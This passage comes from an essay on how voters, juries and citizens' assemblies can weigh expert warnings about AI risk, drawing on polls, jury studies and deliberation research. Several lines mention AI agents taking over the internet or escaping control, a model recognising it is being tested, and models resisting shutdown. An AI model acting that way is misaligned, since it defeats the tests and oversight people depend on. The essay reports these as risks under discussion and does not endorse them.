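Amodei also answered sceptics who might ask why anyone should slow down now, when earlier calls for a pause came to nothing. He wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones, and compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Trump didn't address the implications of the Hugging Face attack in this way in his posts. He grouped AI risk with climate change, which he also calls a hoax. His other argument, that a slowdown would help China, is serious, and Amodei accepts that it limits how far democracies can slow down.

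The agreement among the four chief figures of the leading labs is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they spoke within nine hours of one another and three were responding to the fourth. Musk had been warning about AI for years, so his agreement owes less to Amodei's essay. Coxon also had support inside Anthropic, where Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Colleagues share evidence and friends, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers. But they may also be the only people who have seen the unreleased models.

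A list of supporters also doesn't show what share of people agree. Nobody counted the employees who read July's statement and declined to sign it. A survey such as Field's is a better guide to the balance of opinion, even with its low response rate.

*Credentials* are less help to voters than they might hope. Hassabis has a Nobel Prize and LeCun has a Turing Award, yet they disagree. Coxon worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so he was well placed to see how fast models were improving. That doesn't make him an authority on whether people can control them. Huang's expertise is in chips, and Trump has no technical credentials. Trump's supporters may learn from his remark where their party stands, but they can't learn anything from it about the technology.

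Some of the disagreement within the industry was about who should set the pace of AI development, not whether AI is dangerous. ABC News quotes Microsoft's Satya Nadella as welcoming "deliberate pacing" but objecting to control by "a handful of entities". Zuckerberg also said that labs should move only as fast as safety allowed. Someone who heard only that technology leaders were split might wrongly conclude that half of them saw no danger.

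*Track record* is the hardest test to apply here. Experts have mostly underestimated AI progress, which favours people who expected it to be fast. But in the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy had no significant relationship with beliefs about existential risk. Someone who correctly predicts what AI will do in mathematics can still be wrong about whether it will escape control.

Amodei feared that, between March and September 2027, agents could become able to take over the internet. Voters could hold this against him if evaluators found nothing close to that ability by then, though evaluators would need access to the best models to check. Coxon said that some people who build AI think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, but a voter deciding about a one-year slowdown can't wait that long to see whether they are right. Trump's claim has no date, and only a disaster could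 refute it, which would be too late to help the voter decide.

### Whether the warnings cost the speakers anything

*Interests* need more attention, because people usually believe a warning more readily if it hurts the person who gives it. The clearest example is Coxon, who gave up a job at a company preparing to sell shares to the public and left the industry. Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt", and it seems unlikely that he would quit his job to promote the company he was leaving.

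The chief executives' position is less clear. In ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Trump asks when the leaders of an industry have ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a criticism, but it is also the best argument for believing them. If strict rules would ruin their companies, the executives must be very worried to ask for them.

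The opposite reading is that the rules would help the companies. Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than new competitors can, so regulation may protect firms that are already ahead. Economists use the term *regulatory capture* for an industry getting a regulator to serve its interests. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Berkowitz suggests another motive, that asking for restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal.

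David Sacks wrote that if Anthropic and OpenAI didn't slow down voluntarily, people would know that the statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season trick. This is a sensible test, because a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its rivals. Suppose a listener thinks the executives are equally likely to be alarmed or to want only favourable rules. If 80% of alarmed executives and 40% of the others would call for a coordinated slowdown, the call should raise the listener's estimate that they are alarmed from 50% to 67%. Suppose instead that one of them stops all frontier training for a year while rivals carry on. If 20% of alarmed executives and only 1% of the others would do that, the halt alone should raise the estimate from 50% to 95%.

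The companies have made relatively small sacrifices since September. OpenAI's latest training pause and Anthropic's six-week postponement both count to some degree by Sacks's standard, but Lifland estimates that a postponement like Anthropic's gains only two or three days. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which may have cost its investors more. These actions make it more likely that the executives are sincere, though they could still be wrong about the risk.

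Reassuring statements deserve the same scrutiny. Huang said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. Nvidia sells the chips those companies use, so he would have reason to say this whether or not it was safe. Experts may also lean this way for reasons other than money. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, cite earlier research that found experts particularly tolerant of risks from technology in their own field. Their 2021 surveys covered 3,524 American adults and 425 students who had just finished a graduate AI course. The students were more supportive of using AI than the public was, but no more supportive of regulating it. Safety researchers' careers, on the other hand, depend on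 other people taking the danger seriously.

Outside checks can make up for an expert's doubtful motives, as Lupia and McCubbins argue in their account of persuasion. Musk has suggested that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two, because they have the skill to find faults and an incentive to "keep the others honest". Competitors do have that incentive, but they might also agree to overlook faults they all share, so evaluators whom no lab pays would be more convincing.

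### Trusting the warning but not the speaker

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 24% of Americans have a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% have little or none. It also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% would require developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Most Americans therefore share a worry that AI executives have stated, though most have little or no trust in those executives.

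These views are compatible. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless has an extra reason to fear what they build, and may treat an insider's warning as an admission, but would still want somebody else to write the rules. September's statements may also have had little effect on public concern. The poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, and people were more worried about humans misusing AI (52%) than about AI agents acting by themselves (33%).

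People say they are more likely to believe information verified by scientists than by companies. In AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 American adults that summer, 49% said they were very or extremely likely to believe information that scientists had verified. The figure was 39% for an academic institution, 19% for federal agencies and 13% for a business. Academic researchers with no stake in a lab could therefore be useful intermediaries on AI risk, although many haven't seen the unreleased models.

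Only 12% said they were that likely to believe something because it came from someone they agreed with politically. People may misjudge this, since experiments show that many follow their party.

### Party cues on AI

At first politicians had no party line on AI to follow. *How new issues become polarized* studied legislators during the early years of AI policy and found broad support in both parties, which it attributes partly to the lack of "established partisan cues". Voters were not clearly divided either. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (July 2026), 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that political ideology didn't predict support for regulating AI. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI and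 among those who thought it riskier.

Party differences already existed on other questions. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. Beliefs about whom AI would help or hurt economically correlated with people's politics, which politicians could exploit. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were the most in favor of having AI systems moderate their output, much like their parties' leaders. This is consistent with people following their parties' cues, but they might equally have chosen parties that already shared their views.

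Some opinions seem to have shifted with control of the government, without requiring anyone to learn about technical AI risk. Republicans became more supportive of AI development than Democrats from December 2024, the month after their party won the presidency and Congress, according to *Support for AI Development* (2024). The two parties' supporters held similar views of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them, according to an Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). Democrats also became more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern, according to a February survey in the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

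Trump's posts of 14 September gave Republicans a much plainer cue. In them he accused Democrats of stoking a panic and put AI risk in the same category as the Russia investigation (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). In a poll from the following week, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, 2026, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*).

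July's survey had asked a different question, so the remark may not explain this gap. People who all see at least some risk can still disagree about whether it is very serious. A longer comparison also suggests that opinion moved mostly on the left. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI could end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Liberals may have been responding to new evidence about AI, or to its embrace by a president they dislike.

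Many Republicans didn't follow Trump's cue at once. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI. While 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% weren't sure. AP's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that in October about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast. Large majorities in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and few people thought one party handled the issue better than the other.

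The cue was also unstable. Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump described six companies' promises about outside evaluation as "morally binding". Polls can't separate the influence of such statements from everything else that happened that month. To measure it, researchers would have to repeat Barber and Pope's experiment on AI policy, telling some Republicans that Trump supports a licensing rule and others that he opposes it. For now, enough Republicans are undecided that good explanations could still reach them before a party position does.

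### A talk at Harvard

Direct explanation can change minds quickly, as an event in March 2026 showed. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, including that models trained on human writing might be better at understanding human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

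About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after surveys of 89 of them. They asked attendees to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded, by choosing one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The average estimate, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

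| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Supporters of a slowdown could find this encouraging. An hour was enough to affect people who knew little, and they had chosen to give up their evening. Kestin and Soares also point out that people who changed their estimates tended to become more confident, and interpret this as a sign of genuine updating.

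But skilled persuasion can also make people more confident. The survey had no questions about facts, so nobody can tell whether attendees understood AI better afterwards. It also had no comparison group or later follow-up. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who is also one of the study's two authors. The expert row is especially weak evidence, because those ten people rated their own expertise and only two changed their answers.

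Before the event, people who knew more about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who knew less. Afterwards, the people who knew less gave higher estimates than those who knew more. That is not what we would expect if the talk had simply passed on what well-informed people know. Even before the event, estimates across the whole audience were far above the 5% median of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, although those researchers weren't told to assume unimpeded development.

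A more generous explanation is that the experts had presumably heard Soares's arguments before and already taken them into account, whereas newcomers were hearing good arguments for the first time. But newcomers would also react strongly to bad arguments, because they don't yet know the replies. Kestin's questions gave them some replies, but the conversation was built around one man's book.

A better experiment would randomly assign newcomers to hear either Soares or an equally well-prepared sceptic, then have each group hear the other speaker a week later. Researchers could test whether people understood both cases and ask for their estimates after each talk. Similar final estimates would suggest that the two groups had weighed the same arguments. If each group stayed close to the view of the first speaker it heard, the order of the talks would have decided its opinion.

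## Using lay juries to judge technical testimony

Courts already run something close to that experiment. Jurors who know little about a subject hear an expert from each side and have to decide between them.

In 1901, the American judge Learned Hand doubted that it made sense to ask jurors which expert is right, since courts call experts because jurors don't know the subject. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) reviews the research on how well jurors judge scientific evidence.

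### How expert testimony reaches a jury

In American federal courts, the judge screens expert testimony before jurors hear it. Under the *Daubert* standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, the judge considers whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers and whether specialists generally accept it. If the testimony passes, the lawyer who hired the expert questions them before the jury, and the opposing lawyer cross-examines them. The other side can then call its own expert. After the judge explains the law, the jurors discuss the case in private and vote.

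Judges' screening of expert testimony is less reliable than it sounds. Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff described a psychological study to judges and asked whether they would let an expert testify about it. Some judges read about a sound study, while others read about one with a serious flaw, such as no control group. Only 17% of the judges would have admitted the testimony, and those who read about the sound study were no more likely to admit it than those who read about a flawed one. Judges also seem to rely on cues such as the expert's field. *Scientific Disciplines and the Admissibility of Expert Evidence in Courts*, by O'Brien, Hawkins and Loesch, examined 575 decisions on disputed expert evidence and found that judges favoured natural scientists.

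Jurors may trust judges' screening of evidence more than they should. N. J. Schweitzer and Michael Saks reported in 2009 that people assume judges have vetted scientific evidence, and find it more persuasive in court than elsewhere. Judges may let weak evidence in because they expect cross-examination to expose it, so judges and jurors can each end up relying on a check that the other hasn't made.

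### Comparing juries with judges

In most trials, researchers can't check whether the jury's verdict was right, so they compare it with the one the judge would have given. *The American Jury* (Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, 1966) did this for 3,576 criminal trials from the 1950s. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison for about 300 trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. The table counts each deadlocked jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

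| | 1950s trials | 2000–2001 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Judge and jury both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because two decision-makers who each convict most defendants will often agree by chance. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, calculated that chance alone would produce 62% agreement in both sets of trials.

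Judge and jury can also agree because both are wrong. Spencer showed how to estimate accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose that judge and jury are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

rate of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Without the deadlocked juries, agreement in the newer trials was 77%, which gives a p of 87%. On that estimate, about one verdict in eight was wrong. (A p of 13% fits the equation equally well, since two deciders who were nearly always wrong would agree just as often. Spencer assumes that courts do better than that.)

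The true figure is probably lower than 87%, because judges and juries hear the same witnesses and can fall for the same lie. If both were wrong together in 10% of trials, and each was right in half of their disagreements, the jury would be right only about 79% of the time. Spencer also warns that the four courts were not a random sample. Agreement ranged from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix.

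For technical cases, the most relevant finding is that judges and juries disagree about as often in complicated trials as in simple ones. If jurors had misunderstood difficult evidence, we would expect them to disagree with judges more often in complicated trials. But judges may have misunderstood it too. Hans cites a study in which only about 7% of federal judges had majored in science or technology at college.

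Confusion does not explain most disagreements between judges and juries. When judges rated the evidence at the midpoint of a seven-point scale, they would have convicted about 65% of the time, while juries convicted about half the time. Juries seem to want stronger proof. Kalven and Zeisel also thought that close evidence "liberated" jurors to follow their own values, an idea that *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) revisits. If that is right, a jury asked a purely factual question about AI might answer according to its feelings about AI companies whenever the evidence was close.

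### What real jurors do with experts

Arizona lets jurors ask witnesses written questions, and it allowed Shari Diamond and colleagues to record the deliberations of fifty civil juries. Of the 257 questions those jurors asked experts, a third were about what had caused the harm and only 5.8% were about credentials or experience. During deliberations, the jurors with the best understanding of the evidence explained it to the others and tended to have the most influence.

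Interviews support the same conclusion. Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Valerie Hans spoke to 55 jurors from seven civil trials for a 2003 article and found that they had weighed both the expert and the content of the testimony. People may flatter themselves when describing how they reached a decision, so Diamond's recordings are better evidence. Still, neither group of jurors has much in common with Jason Brennan's imaginary juries, which ignore the evidence or convict out of prejudice.

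Richard Lempert instead looked at the outcomes of thirteen complex trials that scholars or journalists had studied closely, on subjects such as polluted groundwater, trade secrets in chemistry and junk bonds. He thought eleven of the verdicts were highly or moderately defensible. Jurors often misunderstood some of the science but usually grasped enough to decide the case. In the trade secrets trial, the chemistry baffled them, but they didn't need to understand it to reach a fair verdict.

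Some of the failures began with the lawyers or the judge. In a trial over asbestosis, a lung disease, the plaintiffs' expert said the disease gets worse over time. Jurors wrongly concluded that every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst-affected one, and set the damages accordingly. The defence never called a witness to correct them. A jury learns only what the two sides choose to tell it, which could be a serious problem if an AI company held most of the evidence about its own model.

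### A bank robbery and two hairs

Experiments can test understanding directly because the researchers know which answers are right. The most realistic one is reported in *Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007). The researchers recruited 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware, divided them into 60 juries of eight, and showed them a filmed trial about a bank robbery.

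The main evidence was two hairs from a sweatshirt the robber had thrown away. Their mitochondrial DNA matched the defendant's. People inherit this DNA only from their mothers and share it with their maternal relatives, so it can't identify one person the way ordinary DNA can. The prosecution's expert said the match ruled out 99.98% of white men, leaving about six possible sources in the area. The defence's expert allowed for *heteroplasmy*, in which one person carries slightly different versions of this DNA, and calculated 99.80%, leaving 57 possible sources.

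Jurors understood the basic biology well. The script included a false lead, a half-brother with the same father as the defendant but a different mother. No expert or lawyer explained that his DNA wouldn't match, yet 90% of jurors worked it out. Jurors answered an average of 5.6 out of eight factual questions correctly before deliberation and 5.8 after it. That is a small gain for a process meant to pool what people know, and part of it may come from answering the same questions twice.

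Jurors did worse where the two sides disagreed. The prosecutor argued that heteroplasmy was irrelevant because the defendant didn't have it. This was wrong because the FBI's method couldn't rule out men whose DNA differed slightly from the sample, whatever the defendant's own DNA. About two-thirds of jurors gave the correct answer on the questionnaire, but in the recorded discussions some accepted the prosecutor's argument and dismissed the defence's expert because of it.

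Some jurors also accepted his claim that there was only a 0.02% chance that the defendant was innocent. If six local men match and the defendant is one of them, the DNA alone gives a one-in-six chance that the hairs are his. On the defence's figures, the chance is one in 57. The scar on the defendant's cheek and his sudden supply of cash should raise those chances, but jurors had to combine the two kinds of evidence for themselves. Other jurors made the opposite mistake and agreed with the defence that the DNA was worthless because it matched other people too. *Science in the Jury Box*, a second article that covers the statistical testimony, reports that errors favouring the defence were more common than those favouring the prosecution.

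Jurors with more education, and those who had taken more science and mathematics courses, scored higher. Epistocrats could use this to argue for *special juries* of educated people, which England and the United States once used routinely. Hans advises against them, partly because scientific knowledge can help people defend what they already believe. In one study, people who knew more science were more biased in judging information about climate change. Diverse juries also tend to discuss the evidence more thoroughly, and in the DNA experiment deliberation helped the least educated jurors most.

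### Impressive experts and hidden flaws

The DNA trial used slides and fairly plain language. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) tested what happens when jurors can't follow an expert. They showed 54 adults an hour-long film of a trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused a worker's cancer. The worker's expert made the same points in every version of the film, but he used everyday words in some and phrases such as "hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy" in others. His credentials also varied, from degrees from famous universities and 45 published articles to a more modest record. The opposing expert was always eminent and hard to follow.

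| The worker's expert | Jurors siding with the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, high credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, high credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Better credentials almost doubled the jurors' estimate when the language was technical, but gave the expert no advantage when it was plain. The expert with modest credentials did better in plain language, though that difference could easily be chance, since each version had only 12 to 16 viewers. The jurors also saw no cross-examination and never deliberated.

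Talking about credentials can even help when jurors deliberate as a group. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) gave mock juries two experts, one of whom had much better research. Cross-examination that exposed the flaws in the weaker research helped individual jurors choose correctly. During deliberation, jurors who already favoured the better expert became more persuasive when they also mentioned the experts' credentials, probably because some of the other jurors found that easier to follow than an argument about method. Mentioning credentials would presumably also make jurors who favoured the wrong expert more persuasive.

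Jurors can understand testimony given in clear language and still not notice that the research behind it is bad. In a survey that Hans cites, only about 60% of American adults could explain the value of a control group. In a 2010 experiment, McAuliff and Tejah Duckworth found that people eligible for jury service rated a study lower when it had no control group, but not when it had subtler faults, such as a researcher whose expectations could have influenced the results.

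*How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in laypeople who read short summaries of research on false memories. They trusted a study of about 1,000 people more than a study of about ten, but they trusted a single study as much as a meta-analysis, which combines many. None of these differences changed how guilty they thought the suspect was. Participants with doctorates did rate meta-analyses as more reliable, but their judgements of guilt did not change either. A juror hearing testimony about AI might notice that a developer had run a safety test only ten times and still miss the possibility that the model had recognised it as a test.

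Having an opposing expert point out such faults works only some of the time. In an experiment by Lora Levett and Kovera, hearing a second expert made jurors more sceptical of the first even when the first expert's research was good. Other researchers found that a defence expert could cancel out fingerprint evidence by calling the prints too poor to judge. This helps an innocent defendant, but it also suggests that an AI company could neutralise a careful critic by hiring someone to disagree.

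### Aids for jurors

The National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005) describes how the DNA experiment also tested four remedies that are easy to provide. Ten juries had no help. The others could take notes, and some could also send in questions, use a checklist or consult a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary. Ten of these juries had all four remedies.

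Jurors with the notebook or the checklist understood the evidence better after deliberation than jurors without them. The checklist divided the problem into steps, starting with whether the sweatshirt was the robber's and ending with how likely the hairs were to be the defendant's. Taking notes made no measurable difference, perhaps because the film lasted only about an hour. Asking questions made no measurable difference either, and only 22% of the jurors who were allowed to ask them did.

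These benefits were modest. When the researchers compared each set of ten juries with the ten that had no help, they found no significant differences. They found an advantage for the notebook and the checklist when they pooled all the juries that had each aid and compared them with those that didn't. Jurors who had a notebook as well as their own notes, and jurors who had all four aids, also did better than jurors who could only take notes.

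Changing the order of the testimony might also help. In a long trial, jurors may hear one expert days or weeks before the other. Diamond suggests scheduling the two experts back to back so that jurors can compare their answers while they still remember both.

Jurors could also take a short course before the testimony begins, as judges in patent cases often do. A small study found that a video about the patent system greatly increased potential jurors' knowledge, but some patent lawyers objected that the video favored the Patent Office. An introduction to AI risk would draw the same objection, since whoever wrote it would have to decide how much time to give to extinction.

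Judges can also appoint a neutral expert, though they rarely do. In the best-known example, thousands of women blamed silicone breast implants for diseases of the immune system. Juries had already awarded some of them millions of dollars when a federal judge, Sam Pointer, appointed four independent scientists to review the evidence. In 1998 the scientists reported that the evidence didn't show implants caused those diseases. A neutral panel frees jurors from choosing between two paid witnesses, but the judge has to find experts whom both sides will accept. That could be difficult in AI, where many of the most knowledgeable people work for the leading companies or have publicly taken sides.

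### The science court

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted to take technical questions away from laypeople. In 1967 he proposed what became known as the *science court*. Scientists on each side of a public dispute would present their evidence and cross-examine each other. A panel of scientists from other fields would then rule on the facts, and elected politicians would decide what to do about them. A presidential advisory group recommended an experiment in 1976, but the government never set up the court.

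Minnesota came close to holding a science court in the late 1970s, when farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line across their land. Governor Rudy Perpich suggested one to examine the line's effects on health and safety. The farmers also wanted it to consider whether the state needed the line and whether the utilities should be allowed to take their land. The two sides couldn't agree on the questions, so the hearing never took place.

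A science court on AI could break down in the same way. A company might want the judges to rule only on whether its model had passed a test, while its critics asked whether anyone should build such a model. Even the factual question of how likely a catastrophe is depends on what counts as one. A lay jury avoids part of this problem because the same people can decide both what happened and whether it was reasonable. But its verdict doesn't show whether the disagreement was about the facts or about what was reasonable.

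### Recent trials over technology

Juries have begun to decide cases about automated driving and social media. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction and hit two people. The driver was reaching for his phone with his foot on the accelerator. Jurors had to decide whether the car was defective, whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers of the danger, and whether either problem had helped cause the crash. The victims' experts criticised Tesla for letting people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, while Tesla blamed the driver. The jury held Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

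In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had harmed her mental health as a child. The two sides disputed whether such apps are addictive and whether her problems had other causes, such as her family life. The jurors had to decide whether the companies had been careless and whether that had been a substantial factor in harming her, but not how social media affects children in general.

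A jury may have to reach a verdict while scientists are still undecided. Many people with the cancer non-Hodgkin's lymphoma have sued Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup. One jury concluded that Roundup had probably caused Edwin Hardeman's cancer. The judge in that trial, whom Hans quotes, found credible evidence on both sides and wrote that "the metaphorical jury is still out" on glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient. Juries in other Roundup cases have found for Monsanto. Juries can reach different verdicts for different plaintiffs, but a country has to make a single decision about whether to license a particular AI training run.

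### Past events and forecasts

All these juries were asked about something that had already happened, such as whether hairs came from the defendant's head or what caused Hardeman's cancer. Those questions had answers, even when nobody could be sure of them. A jury on AI risk would estimate the chance of an event that may never occur. Experts couldn't point to earlier cases, and the judge might exclude much of their testimony because a forecast of human extinction has no known error rate and specialists don't agree on how to make one.

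A verdict also depends on the burden of proof. In most civil cases, the person suing has to show that their claim is more likely true than not. Suppose jurors accept the 5% median estimate from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. If asked whether AI will probably cause a catastrophe, they would have to find for the companies, although few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. If the law instead made developers prove that the risk was below 1%, the same jurors would find against them on the same estimate. The verdict would therefore depend on a burden set before any expert testified, and setting it is a decision about acceptable risk rather than a technical one.

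Courts sometimes find out that a jury was wrong, for example when DNA clears a prisoner. They can then change how they treat the kind of evidence that misled the jury. If a jury wrongly approved a dangerous training run, there might be nobody left who could learn from the mistake. A mistaken decision to block a safe run might never be discovered, because the run wouldn't take place.

Juries are better suited to disputes about how AI companies have behaved. Jurors could decide whether a developer ran the tests it had promised, hid a bad result, or gave outside evaluators the access it claimed. Emails and computer logs can help settle such questions, and witnesses can be punished for lying. Voters who followed the verdicts would learn something about which companies to believe, even if no juror had estimated the chance of a catastrophe.

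## Running a minipublic on a technical question

Unlike most juries, a minipublic can consider what might happen in the future and attach conditions to its answer. For example, members might support large training runs only while outside evaluators find no sign that a model resists shutdown. On a technical question, this freedom is of little use unless members learn enough to follow the evidence and can judge between experts who disagree.

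*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisers have run more than 1,000 minipublics worldwide. Two discussed AI in autumn 2025. In October, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law. In November, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, writing proposals on AI policy.

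### Drawing the sample

Organisers usually hold two lotteries, as *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes. They invite a random sample of the population, then draw members from those who accept, adjusting the odds so that the final group matches the population on traits such as age, gender and income.

Most people turn the invitation down. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 7,000 letters produced 734 completed questionnaires and 177 people willing to attend for four days, or 2.5% of those invited. The table compares them with the 40 who took part.

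| | Survey respondents | Volunteers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| From Vaud, the canton where EPFL is | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| On the political right (8–10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the other respondents, and the second lottery partly corrected this. But organisers can correct only for traits they measure. Estlund makes the same objection to picking a representative set of educated voters. The EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little about AI. A shop assistant who gives up two weekends to discuss AI is probably more curious about it than most shop assistants.

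Organisers can check for this by comparing volunteers' opinions with everyone else's before the meeting. EPFL's questionnaire asked all 734 respondents what worried them about AI, so it could have supported such a comparison, though not one that included the 90% who never replied.

### Agreeing on a briefing and choosing experts

Next, members need an account of the subject that neither side considers rigged. For a deliberative poll, an advisory group that includes people on opposing sides of the issue usually reviews the briefing before participants see it. The briefing sets out several policies with arguments for and against each. *Better Together?* (2024) cites research in which groups discussed an AI system's recommendation more often and more productively when they had both its pros and its cons.

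Even when the briefing is balanced, the question put to members can be slanted. *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*, by Malkin and Alnemr, compares deliberative projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In Meta's project, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States questioned competing experts about how AI chatbots should develop and interact with people, according to Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the Stanford lab. Someone who thought that companies should build more capable models more slowly, or not at all, would have had trouble expressing that view in answer to the question. Organisers can check for this simply by letting members add their own options, because members will add many if the question leaves out something important.

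EPFL avoided much of this problem by having the assembly's members choose the issues. Its choice of experts is easier to criticise. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, which organised the assembly, gave the introduction to AI on the first day and spoke again on the second, covering Swiss AI initiatives among other topics. The members later called for lasting public funding of AI research and gave as examples EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss model that EPFL helped to build.

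The talk may not have caused this. In the survey beforehand, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject can't easily tell what a speaker left out, so their rating is weak evidence of balance. Organisers could learn more by asking a critic of the host to review the programme, or by giving half the small groups a different introduction and comparing their proposals.

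Experts may also settle a question of value without noticing, for instance by calling a model "safe enough". To detect this, organisers could ask members at the start and the end how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept for some stated benefit. If their answers move towards the witnesses' risk tolerance without anyone giving them a new reason to accept more or less risk, the witnesses have probably influenced their values as well as informing them.

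### Discussing the evidence

Members usually talk in small groups with a trained moderator and agree on questions to put to the experts in a session for everyone. The groups then meet again to discuss the answers. This helps members find out what they have misunderstood, but it also lets them influence one another.

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that discussion favours people whom others are already inclined to listen to, such as the educated, the wealthy, men and white people, so an argument may lose because of who makes it. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker found some support for this in a 2012 experiment with groups of five. Where women were a small minority and the group decided by majority vote, women spoke for much less than an equal share of the time. The gap disappeared when groups with few women had to decide unanimously,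 or when majority-rule groups contained many women, so organisers can address it through the decision rule or the makeup of the group.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried instead about *group polarisation*, in which people who lean the same way become more extreme after talking to each other. In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie gathered about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions in groups from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

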